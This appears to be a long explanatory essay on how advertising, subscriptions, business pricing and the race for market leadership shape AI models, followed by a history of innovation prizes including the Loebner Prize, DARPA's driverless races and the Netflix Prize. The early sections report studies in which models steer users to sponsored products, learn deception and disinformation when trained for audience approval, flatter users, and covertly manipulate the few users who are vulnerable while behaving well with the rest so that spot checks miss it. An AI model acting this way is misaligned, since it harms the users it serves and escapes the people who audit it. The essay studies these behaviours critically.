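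Instructions to put the customer first helped with many models but not all. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when the researchers told them to consider only the customer.

These results show what a business can get a model to do by adding a few sentences to its instructions, which any company that builds a sales assistant can do. They don't describe ChatGPT's ads, since OpenAI says it keeps advertisers out of the answers and nobody has shown otherwise. The models are about a year old, and companies have released newer ones since. The wide spread between models is perhaps the most useful finding, because it means the bias isn't inevitable and a buyer can test for it.

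In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), an early version of *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that put personalized product placements in its answers. It sorted each request into one of 576 topics, guessed the user's demographics, interests and personality from the conversation, and picked one of ten candidate products for the topic. Adding the ads lowered performance by only about 2% on some benchmarks.

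The researchers then gave each of 179 people a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. People rated the answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and more helpful than the answers without ads. Those given labelled ads found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, though about half of them didn't notice any ads. Once the researchers explained what the chatbot had been doing, participants called it manipulative. They used an unfamiliar chatbot for only half an hour, so the study can't show how people would react over months. But the result is awkward for any company that uses ratings to judge whether its ads do harm, because ratings were highest in the group with hidden ads.

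### Training for approval

A company can also keep advertisers out of the answers and still train the model toward whatever brings people back. Few outsiders can observe this training directly, so researchers have run it themselves on small models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news stories. For each topic, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, chose between them. One training method taught the model to write more like the winning version. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

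El and Zou then tested the trained models against the originals on new topics and used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. The results with text feedback are below. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of the contests.

| Model and task | Gain in wins (points) | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
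| Llama, sales | 5.9 | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Across both training methods and five kinds of harm, harmful content rose in 18 of 20 cases. The two exceptions were both for Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. Most of the absolute changes were only a percentage point or two, though some relative increases were large, and disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled. The abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from two different training runs of Llama.

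El and Zou checked one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. So the persuasion carries over to humans, at least in that task. The harm may look different in a large commercial model, which gets far more training on honesty than these two. But the experiment does show that models can learn to deceive without being asked to, since the researchers rewarded only the audience's preference and even told the models to stay truthful.

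The same incentives favor flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who talked to a flattering model about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that judged the two models by ratings or return visits would choose the flattering one.

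A chatbot's average behavior can look good even if it manipulates a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

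None of these three experiments involved an advertiser, so they apply to companies that sell subscriptions too.

### What subscribers and businesses pay for

Advertising is currently a minor source of income for AI companies. According to Fortune, which cited The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, so even the holiday peak in advertising was about 6% of it. Anthropic has no advertising income. Comparing prizes and commitments only with advertising would therefore leave out most of the money that currently shapes AI systems.

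These payments differ in how one extra message changes the company's profit. Suppose a user sends *n* messages a month, and each costs the company *c* in computing. If ads bring in *a* per message, monthly profit from that user is *n*(*a* − *c*). If the user pays a flat monthly fee *F*, profit is *F* − *nc* for as long as the user keeps subscribing. If a business pays a price *q* per message, profit is *n*(*q* − *c*).

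With a flat fee, an extra message only adds cost unless it makes the user more likely to renew. This is an advantage over advertising, because the company does best when customers get what they need quickly and stay happy. But the company also has a reason to ration its heaviest users or give them weaker answers that cost less to produce. With ads, an extra message is profitable as soon as *a* exceeds *c*. Ads bring in around $2.50 per weekly user per year, so *a* may still be below *c* for many answers. If so, the incentive to prolong conversations will grow as the ad business matures, and ChatGPT's present behaviour is a poor guide to the effect of ads.

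Renewal isn't a perfect measure either, because it depends on how useful people think the chatbot is, and the flattery experiments show that people can misjudge this. The company that released HH relied on subscriptions. Subscriptions also reach few people. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites a report that ChatGPT had 35 million subscribers among 800 million weekly users in October 2025, or about 4%. The rest affect subscription income only through the chance that they will upgrade, so a company that relied on subscriptions alone would have little reason to do much for people who could never upgrade.

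Businesses that buy access to AI models through an API usually pay by the amount of text the model reads and writes, which gives the seller a reason to favour long answers and many steps. Competition limits this incentive, because a business can run the same thousand invoices through two models and compare the costs. Of all these payers, businesses are probably the best judges of what they buy, since they can often measure whether the software works or the invoice is right.

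Paying customers judge on their own behalf, though. A lender that uses a chatbot to collect debts pays for repayments, and the borrower's stress doesn't show up in its accounts. Similarly, in the flight-booking experiment, the booking service is the AI company's paying customer, and the traveller is only the service's customer. An AI company could refuse all advertising and still sell a model that steers people to sponsored flights. Neither subscriptions nor business contracts pay for benefits to third parties, such as protection from a scam that a careful model refuses to help write.

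### Market leadership as a prize

Much of the money that AI companies spend comes from investors. They are betting on a company's chance to lead the market when AI becomes much more capable, rather than on this year's sales. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats that lead as a prize that labs race for, and asks how much the race speeds them up.

The model covers a period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable models and safety research. Faster capability research ends the period sooner, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, that would wipe out every lab's stake. The risk at any moment rises with the AI's capability and rate of improvement, and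 falls as safety knowledge builds up. In the calibration, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the risk at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

Gan takes the starting numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, three labs each put half their computing power into capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan calls these numbers illustrative.

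Gan assumes that labs value a reward 0.25% less for each month it is delayed. If all three labs acted together, they would accept another month whenever it lowered the total risk over the period by more than 0.25%. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so it would wait only if the month lowered the risk by more than 0.75%. At the assumed speed, another month lowers the risk by 8.3%, so labs that cared only about avoiding this risk and getting their rewards sooner would slow down a great deal. In the model, the commercial prize keeps them from slowing down, because a lab is more likely to win it by arriving before the others.

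A common rule that set one research share for all three labs, chosen to serve their joint interest, would stretch the period from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. How drastic is that rule? In the calibration, the length *T* in months depends on the share *x* of computing power that goes to capability research:

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1)

Halving the share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period only to about 22 months, because computing power doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches each stage. Putting *T* = 69 into the formula gives a share of about 0.06%. At that share, the labs would nearly stop capability research at first and rely on the growth of their data centres for further progress. A rule that strict would be hard to agree on and even harder to enforce.

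The main weakness of the calculation is that Gan doesn't measure how strongly the prize motivates labs. He assumes that labs race at 50% and then sets the strength of the contest to whatever makes that choice rational, so he attributes to the prize everything that impatience and shared risk can't explain. Labs might also race because their leaders think the danger is much smaller than 75%, or because they expect a rival to be careless if it wins. The result also depends on the starting numbers. If the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest makes the assumed racing speed rational. The share of the extra risk that the prize explains also depends on the order of the calculation. Averaged over both orders, it is 65% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%.

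The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. A race distorts how fast a company builds and how much care it takes, whoever its customers are. The experiments on advertising can't show this, because advertising distorts what a company builds. The sponsor of a formal prize can write safety into the conditions for winning, but a race for market leadership has no sponsor to do that. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, audits can lower the risk but don't slow the race, since each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less.

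In the model, the race ends if labs immediately publish every finding about capabilities. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research moves all of them forward, so each bears all the danger that its research adds. Real labs publish late and selectively, and publication also helps foreign rivals.

Gan's common rule serves the labs' interests, not everyone's. It leaves out what the public would gain from having better AI sooner, such as new medicines, and what the public would lose in a catastrophe. These omissions push in opposite directions, and the model gives no way to tell which is larger. The labs' payoff also excludes benefits to customers, although less research would leave more computing power to serve them.

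### The size of commercial money

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is about $740 billion, most of it for AI. The sponsors of the vaccine commitment described earlier put up $1.5 billion, which the four companies would spend in about 18 hours at that rate. The spaceflight XPRIZE was worth $10 million, and the British government's commitment to buy AI chips is worth up to £100 million.

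The comparison is a little unfair to the public schemes, because capital spending buys assets that companies use for many years and many products, while a prize aims at one result. A prize can also attract far more effort than it pays for. But no public sponsor will outbid the market for the general direction of AI development. Public money will add to commercial money, and a developer who receives both will respond to both. If an AMC that rewards good answers and reliability joined advertising in the four-activity example, each at a rate of 1, the surplus would rise from −1.5 to 1.5. The AMC alone achieves 4, because with advertising present the developer would keep building habit-forming features for the advertisers. Public money has the most effect on work that no customer pays for, such as speech recognition for a language with few speakers, where a modest sum may be the only funding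 available.

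## What three centuries of innovation prizes achieved

Governments and learned societies have long offered prizes for inventions. A prize may lead inventors to work harder on what they were already doing, or to take up a problem they would otherwise have left alone. The change of direction matters more for work that no customer pays for.

### How a prize works

A prize sponsor sets a goal, a way of judging entries and usually a deadline. Some sponsors pay whoever reaches the goal first, which rewards speed. Others pay for the best entry on the closing date, which leaves more room for quality but makes judging harder. If nobody succeeds, the sponsor loses only what it spent running the contest.

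A prize's goal is its performance measure, and it is easy to set badly. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia. The test had to be 99% accurate, cost less than 25 cents and give immediate results that a health worker with a primary education and two hours' training could read. Nobody claimed the money. The economist Heidi Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, cites this as a possible case of too many requirements, though nobody knows whether a larger sum would have worked.

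A contestant can also meet every requirement with a product that few people want. In 1992 a group of American electric utilities offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical specifications in 1993, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 units by 1997. Sales fell short, apparently because the refrigerator was expensive, and Whirlpool never collected. The sales condition kept the utilities from paying for an unpopular product, but it didn't lead many households to buy efficient refrigerators.

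Sponsors today often let winners keep their patents. *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), a guide from Challenge Works, whose business is running prizes, summarizes a theoretical argument for this by Galasso, Mitchell and Virag. A sponsor can write some qualities into the rules, such as speed or accuracy, but not others, such as ease of use. Contestants who can win only cash will neglect whatever the rules omit, while a patent lets them earn from those other qualities through later sales. A prize combined with a patent therefore encourages more of the qualities that matter than either reward alone, but only to the extent that customers notice the qualities the rules omit and pay for them.

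### How many contestants?

In a common textbook model, each entrant's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. If *n* identical entrants compete for a prize *V*, each does best by spending *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². For a prize of £100,000, two entrants spend £25,000 each and ten spend £9,000 each. Total spending rises from £50,000 to £90,000, but each entrant tries less hard. Some economists have concluded from models like this that the ideal number of contestants is two.

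The sponsor needs only one good entry, however. Suppose that every £1,000 spent adds a point of quality and that luck adds or subtracts some points, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of *s*. On average, luck adds 0.56*s* for the luckier of two entrants and 1.54*s* for the luckiest of ten. The best of two entries then scores about 25 + 0.56*s* and the best of ten scores 9 + 1.54*s*, so ten entrants are better once *s* exceeds about 16. This is a rough combination of two models, since luck would also affect how much people spend, but it shows why open entry suits problems where nobody knows which approach will work. In 1418, the builders of Florence's cathedral invited anyone to propose a way of building its dome, and they chose Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker.

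Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested the trade-off between effort and breadth of search on 9,661 contests run by TopCoder, a platform where skilled programmers compete to write algorithms. The contests covered 645 problems, and TopCoder often gave the same problem to several groups of different sizes at once, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of group size. Adding rivals generally lowered scores, but lowered the best score by less. On problems that drew on a single field of knowledge, the loss of effort outweighed the benefit of a broader search, and larger groups did worse. On problems that combined several fields, which the researchers treated as more uncertain, larger groups produced better winning solutions. Because TopCoder chose the problems, the study can't show whether a prize draws people to a problem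 they would otherwise have ignored.

Offering one large prize instead of several smaller ones can also push people towards riskier ideas. Challenge Works describes an experiment by Graff Zivin and Lyons that invited contestants to propose software to help small clinics in Mexico share equipment. Some competed for a single $15,000 prize, and others for the same sum split among the ten best proposals. About a third of each group submitted something, and average quality was similar, but judges rated the proposals from teams competing for the single prize about 25% more novel.

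### The longitude prize

Advocates of prizes often begin with the British longitude prize of 1714. Sailors could find their latitude from the sun, but to find their longitude they needed to know the time at a reference point such as their home port. The earth turns one degree every four minutes, so the difference between home time and local time shows how many degrees east or west of home a ship is. Parliament offered £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree, £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree, to be tested on a voyage to the West Indies. To win the full sum, a clock had to be accurate to within two minutes after about six weeks on a rolling ship.

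The Act also required that the method be "practicable and useful at sea". John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, spent decades on the problem. The Board of Longitude, which judged the prize, gave him a series of advances, often £500 at a time, so the prize was partly a grant. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, his fourth timekeeper, which looked like a large pocket watch, was out by 39 seconds after 47 days. This equals about a sixth of a degree of longitude, a third of the error the top prize allowed.

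The commissioners questioned what the figure proved more than the figure itself. One accurate watch might owe something to luck, and it would be little use to a navy if only Harrison could make it. In 1765 Parliament passed a new Act that offered him half the £20,000 if he explained the watch and handed over his timekeepers, and the rest once further copies had been shown to work. Harrison thought he had won under the old rules and that Parliament was changing them. He also distrusted Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, who championed a rival method based on the moon's position and reported poor results after testing the watch at Greenwich. After Harrison appealed to George III, Parliament voted him another £8,750 in 1773. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) describes this as partial payment, and the Board never awarded the top prize to anyone.

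The prize was meant to help ordinary ships know where they were, but the test measured the accuracy of one watch on one voyage. The commissioners were right about that gap. The contestant also had a case, because they tried to close it after he had spent most of his working life on the original terms.

The prize probably affected the direction of Harrison's work, since he set out to meet its terms, and its open rules let a clockmaker compete with astronomers. But shipowners and navies wanted a solution anyway, and there is no way to observe what would have happened without the prize.

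### A century of farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England left much better evidence because it offered prizes in many categories for a hundred years. From 1839 it published a list of prizes about a year before each annual show, and its engineers tested the entries. At ploughing trials they measured the force each plough needed and timed the work. Judges could withhold an award, as they did in 1877 when no sheaf-binding machine was good enough for the gold medal. The American inventor Cyrus McCormick won it the next year with an improved machine.

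Brunt and colleagues collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939. To test whether prizes drew more work to the fields the Society picked, they sorted the machines into twelve categories, counted British patents in the same fields, and checked whether a category attracted more entries and patents in years when the Society offered more for it. Their statistical model allowed for each category's usual level and trend, and for anything that affected all categories in a given year.

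| Change in a category's prizes | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | 1839–1939 | 7% more entrants |
| Twice as many money prizes, same average value | 1839–1939 | 23% more entrants |
| One more medal | 1839–1939 | 12% more entrants |
| Any of these | 1839–1939 | No detectable change in patents |
| Twice as much prize money | 1856–1872 | Less than 1% more patents |
| One more medal | 1856–1872 | 8% more patents |
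| One more gold medal | 1856–1872 | 12–16% more patents |

Entries clearly responded to the prizes, but patents responded only between 1856 and 1872, when the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed cycle. Brunt and colleagues trust those years most, because the rotation kept the Society from favouring fields that were already booming. That is reasonable, but if such favouritism had been the main problem, the other years should have shown a larger effect on patents, and they showed none. Perhaps the rotation worked better because inventors knew which machines would be eligible next. The Society may also have aimed its prizes at lagging machinery in other years, which would have hidden any benefit.

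The researchers also separately counted patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, which suggests the inventions had some value. In the rotation years, a gold medal was associated with 23% more of these patents, but the result was no longer statistically significant after accounting for prize money. The exact percentages deserve little weight because Williams reports somewhat different figures from another version of the study, and the Society announced only 16 gold medals in the whole century.

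The prizes do not appear to have simply drawn inventors away from other machines. Of the 705 people who entered contests during the rotation years, 454 entered more than once, and 95 of those changed category, but a prize did not detectably raise the odds that someone would switch into its category. Patents also rose among agricultural inventors who never entered a contest, possibly because the prize list showed them where farmers needed something better. This is the best evidence that an inducement prize can add work in a chosen field without reducing work in others. It is not conclusive, as the researchers acknowledge, because an inventor might have held back a finished machine until its category came round, or patented something only because rivals would see it at the show.

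### Publicity

A prize can also change what other people work on. In *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, Moser and Nicholas (2013) studied the 1851 Crystal Palace exhibition in London, where judges gave awards to exhibits that already existed. Afterwards, American patenting in the prize-winning technologies rose by 40% compared with the other exhibits. They also examined technologies that *Scientific American* had described on its front page, and concluded that publicity for promising fields may explain much of the effect.

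This kind of comparison can show that inventive work shifted between technologies, but not that the total increased. If two technologies start with 100 patents each and 17 patents' worth of work moves from the loser to the winner, the winner ends up with 117 and the loser with 83. The winner then has about 40% more patents than the loser, although the total is still 200.

Prizes for past scientific work also seem to attract researchers to the winning topics. Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study* describes an analysis led by Brian Uzzi of about 400 prizes awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, reports that the winning topics had 40% more publications and 37% more newcomers than comparable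 topics in the five to ten years after the prize. But the review also cites evidence that scientists working close to a prizewinner's subject lose citations, which suggests that some of the gain is attention taken from neighbouring work.

### Cars, spacecraft and other people's money

The Progressive Automotive X Prize offered $10 million for clean cars that could exceed the equivalent of 100 miles per gallon and go into commercial production. Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) studied the contest in *Grand Innovation Prizes* through observation, interviews and surveys. MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) reports that 111 teams entered 136 vehicles. The teams included start-ups, racing enthusiasts, families and high schools, and many told the researchers that winning was not a major motive and that they wanted publicity, new markets or fun. The organizers had to split the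 contest into two divisions and add two races partway through, but this did not cause a dispute as large as John Harrison's over the longitude prize.

The car teams together spent far more than the prize money, and three of them each spent more than they could have won. The study shows that a prize can attract an unusual mix of people to a problem, but it had no comparison group, so it can't establish how many of them would have built efficient cars anyway.

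Kay's study of two spaceflight contests, which Challenge Works summarizes, comes closer to separating prizes' effect on the direction of innovation from their effect on its amount. The Ansari X Prize, a $10 million award for a reusable crewed craft, mostly sped up projects already under way. The $2 million Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge set a narrow target in an area where nobody was actively working, and it started new work. This suggests that a narrow target in a neglected area is more likely to change the direction of innovation, though two contests are weak evidence for a general rule.

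The lunar lander teams spent about $20 million, ten times the prize, and the Ansari teams spent over $100 million. Kudymowa and colleagues found estimates that put private spending at 2 to 50 times the prize, including one of 40 for the Ansari prize, and guess that large prizes typically attract private spending of 2 to 10 times their value. They did not check the figures, and they suspect that researchers write more about successful prizes. At least one figure on their list is wrong. It puts the agricultural inventors' development costs at three times their winnings, but Brunt and colleagues compared the prize with the sale price of a single machine.

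In the textbook model of a contest, total spending never exceeds the prize, so contestants who together spend ten times that amount must want something besides the prize. The Ansari winner signed a $250 million contract with Virgin Galactic soon afterwards, which helps to explain why contestants spent so much.

Contestants' spending is a cost to society, just as the sponsor's own spending would be, though sponsors like to call it leverage. If a hundred teams spend $100 million on a result worth $60 million, society loses $40 million, however little the sponsor paid. Losing teams learn things and sometimes sell what they built, so not all their spending is wasted. The ratio of contestants' spending to the purse also leaves out the cost of running the contest. Kudymowa and colleagues quote one expert's view that a $50,000 prize might cost $500,000 or more with publicity and administration.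 If contestants spend ten times the purse on such a prize, they add only about a dollar for each dollar the sponsor spends.

### Prestige or cash

The average agricultural prize was about £50, and manufacturers complained that even winners did not recover their expenses. They kept entering because the Society's approval helped them sell machines. Brunt and colleagues found that raising the average value of the money prizes, without offering more of them, did not attract more entrants. Kudymowa and colleagues reviewed six studies of cash and prestige and recommend prioritizing a prize's visibility over its size, although they call the results mixed.

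A field experiment by Boudreau and Lakhani, which Williams describes, is the strongest counterexample. More than 500 programmers worked for ten days on an algorithm for NASA, some for $1,000 in cash and some for a prize without cash. The cash nearly doubled their performance and had the largest effect on the most skilled. The contest lasted only days and left programmers little to sell afterwards, so they had less to gain besides the money.

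A gold medal for a reaping machine was worth a lot because farmers bought reaping machines. When nobody can pay for a product, a medal can't bring in customers, so the sponsor would probably have to offer more cash.

### The case against prizes

Zorina Khan, who objected at the National Academies workshop to letting panels judge value, thinks enthusiasts have misread this history. In *Inventing Prizes*, Khan (2015) surveys evidence from Britain, France and the United States and argues that prizes often rewarded the wrong people for the wrong things. The institutions that offered prizes never paid out most of them. Judges were inconsistent, and winners were not typical of the most important inventors. In her account, European prizes often depended more on who the inventor was than on what the invention could do.

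*Prestige and Profit* (2017), a study of the Royal Society of Arts, matched several thousand prizes from 1750 to 1850 with patent records. For much of that time the Society refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors with something valuable to sell usually patented it instead, leaving the Society to choose among weaker ideas.

Khan also disputes a standard success story, repeated by Williams and by Brunt and colleagues, in which the French government bought Louis Daguerre's photography patent in 1839 and gave the process to the public. According to Khan, Daguerre never held a French patent and won his reward by lobbying for it. If so, the example shows how an inventor can capture a reward scheme, though the public still got the process.

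The Royal Society of Arts' problem came largely from making inventors choose between a patent and a prize. The agricultural society let them have both, and established manufacturers complained that newcomers kept bringing improvements. Most modern sponsors also let winners keep their patents, and Kudymowa and colleagues think this answers much of Khan's criticism. Khan replies that winners are rewarded twice for the same invention, and that a sponsor who is the only buyer can still choose poor goals. Her example is the $30 million Google Lunar X Prize, which gave Google ten years of publicity and ended without a winner.

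Like Khan, Kudymowa and colleagues would reserve prizes for areas where commercial rewards are too weak, such as tropical medicines. But they disagree with Khan about how often a sponsor can judge fairly and set a sensible goal.

### What would have happened anyway?

Williams noted that sponsors had awarded all but a handful of the roughly 200 prizes on a list compiled by the consultancy McKinsey. That high rate may only mean that sponsors picked goals already within reach. One of her examples, the Archon X Prize for Genomics, offered $10 million for fast, cheap and accurate sequencing of 100 human genomes. Companies were already investing heavily in sequencing when the prize began. In 2013, after Williams had written about it, the foundation cancelled the contest because the industry was reaching the goal without it. If a team had won the money a year earlier, the prize might well have become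 a standard example of success.

To measure a prize's effect, researchers need a comparison group, such as technologies that were developing at a similar pace without a prize. Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study, by Brunt and colleagues, that convincingly measured the effect of inducement prizes on the amount of innovation in this way, and doubt that its results from Victorian farm machinery carry over to modern technology. Challenge Works, which has run more than 100 prizes and has an interest in showing that they work, still described rigorous evidence as scarce in July 2026.

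Williams recommends small field experiments. A funder with twenty suitable problems and money for ten prizes could choose ten problems by lottery, announce the prizes, and later compare progress on the problems with and without them. It would also need to check whether the prizes had drawn people away from the other ten problems.

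## Prizes that set targets for AI systems

The best-known AI prizes had no comparison group of the kind Williams recommends, so nobody can say how much additional work they prompted. It is easier to find out what each prize measured, what contestants built, whether anyone used it afterwards, and whether a higher score mattered to people outside the contest.

### The Loebner Prize

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, paid for an annual contest based on the test, first held in Boston in 1991. He offered $100,000 and a gold medal for the first program that judges couldn't tell from a person, according to *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016). Each year the most human-like entry won a smaller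 cash prize and a bronze medal.

At first each program could talk about only one topic. The organizers later dropped that limit and began to control typing speeds, so that fast answers wouldn't reveal which participants were machines.

Contestants found that a program could do well without understanding anything. Joseph Weintraub, who won in 1991, chose "whimsical conversation" as his topic, so a reply that ignored the question seemed to be part of the joke. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes two later winners. The 1997 program expressed strong opinions about a news story on Bill Clinton from the night before, and the 1998 program posed as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. After his program won in 1996, Jason Hutchens wrote an article called "How to pass the Turing test by cheating", which is quoted in *The problem with the Loebner Prize*, from the University of St Andrews.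 He thought the test was inadequate because it depends only on fooling people, which can be very easy.

In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued that the Loebner Prize contest had no clear purpose, that its design ruled out any useful result, and that the technology was too far from the goal for a contest to make sense. He compared it to a prize for human flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time, which would have gone to whoever had the best springs on his shoes. In *why a loebner prize*, Loebner replied that people would enter because somebody was certain to win each year. He wasn't worried that early winners were primitive, because he expected their flaws to encourage others to try.

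A guaranteed award reduces the risk for contestants, who work unpaid until the judging. But if the best entry wins however bad it is, a contestant's program only has to fake an understanding of language better than this year's rivals do, which takes far less work than writing a program that understands language.

The most lasting product of the contest was probably AIML, a chatbot-scripting language that Richard Wallace developed for ALICE, a three-time winner. Hobbyists and some companies used it, but today's chatbots work on different principles. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) notes that nobody had yet won the gold medal, and the last contest took place in 2019. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a Turing test that included GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had built for other purposes. Judges took the model for the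 human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a persona.

In 2016 Shieber drew five principles from inducement prizes that had worked. A sponsor should hold a contest only occasionally, keep some freedom over the award, make the result easy for anyone to see, judge entries against an absolute standard, and choose a goal that contestants can reasonably hope to reach. He still thought the Turing test might be the right criterion for calling a machine intelligent, but it fails as a prize because the goal was out of reach and the yearly award based on it went to the best entry even when all the entries were weak.

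### DARPA's driverless races

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, came much closer to these principles. Congress wanted a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to drive themselves by 2015. In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert within ten hours. The best entry got stuck after a little over seven miles. DARPA kept the money, doubled the prize and held another race in October 2005. Five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

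Stanley's lasers measured the ground accurately only at short range, which would have kept the car slow. The Stanford team therefore used the ground that the lasers marked as safe to train the car's camera system, during the drive, to recognize similar ground much further ahead. This helped the car drive faster on roads it had never seen.

The race still differed from the driving an army needs. It had no traffic, and DARPA gave each team a detailed list of GPS points along the route two hours before the start. Carnegie Mellon University's team used that time to plan speeds partly by hand, with a room full of people at computers. DARPA added traffic in the Urban Challenge of November 2007, held on the streets of a disused air base in California. Vehicles had to cover about 60 miles in six hours, obey traffic law, merge, park and deal with both human drivers and other robots. The course had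 no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Six of the eleven finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon won $2 million.

DARPA also gave eleven Urban Challenge teams up to $1 million each before the race, so this prize was partly a grant, like the longitude prize.

The army fell far short of its 2015 target, and the technology was used mainly in civilian vehicles. In 2009 Google started a self-driving project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and hired Chris Urmson, Carnegie Mellon's technical lead. The project became Waymo, which now sells driverless rides in several American cities. David Hall, who had entered the desert race, developed a spinning laser scanner that five of the six Urban Challenge finishers carried, and for years it was standard equipment on self-driving cars.

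The measure worked well because it was close to what DARPA wanted, and a car that can't drive itself has no easy way to cover 132 miles of desert. But Waymo didn't open driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix until thirteen years after the Urban Challenge, and Google and outside investors spent billions in between, compared with $5.5 million in prizes. Ernst Dickmanns' group in Germany had also driven cars autonomously on motorways in the 1990s, before the races began. The races probably helped most by bringing a few dozen capable people to one problem and showing investors and employers who those people were.

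### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It published 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, by about 480,000 customers, and withheld others for testing. Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Cinematch's error was 0.9525, so the target was 0.8572, a reduction of about a tenth of a star.

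Contestants learned that the easiest way to improve a good model was to average it with others. Suppose two models each have an error *e*, neither is systematically too high or too low, and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ. The average of their predictions has an error of *e*√((1 + ρ)/2). If *e* is 0.90 and ρ is 0.95, the two models make almost the same mistakes, but averaging them cuts the error to 0.889, a 1.3% reduction. Near the end, when teams were competing over hundredths of a percentage point, almost any new model was worth adding, because the score didn't depend on how much computing the combined models needed.

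Rival teams therefore merged to pool their models. In July 2009, two of the merged teams finished with the same test score of 0.8567. Netflix awarded the prize to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos because it had submitted about 20 minutes earlier.

Netflix never deployed the winning ensemble, but it used earlier work from the contest. The team that won a $50,000 progress prize in 2007 had combined 107 models, and Netflix put two of them into service. One of the two, matrix factorization, describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Netflix's engineers first had to rebuild the code, which could handle 100 million ratings but not the company's 5 billion, and couldn't add new ratings. In 2012, two Netflix engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, wrote that the extra accuracy of the final ensemble didn't justify the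 engineering effort.

The contest's measure, the error in predicted ratings, also became less useful as Netflix's service changed. Predicted ratings helped customers who ordered DVDs by post and had to guess what they would enjoy a few days later. Three months into the contest, Netflix began streaming films, and it could soon observe what people played, finished and abandoned. The measure also gives a mistake about a film the customer will never watch the same weight as one about a film at the top of the list. However, Yehuda Koren, a member of the winning team, found that small reductions in error could noticeably improve the top few suggestions.

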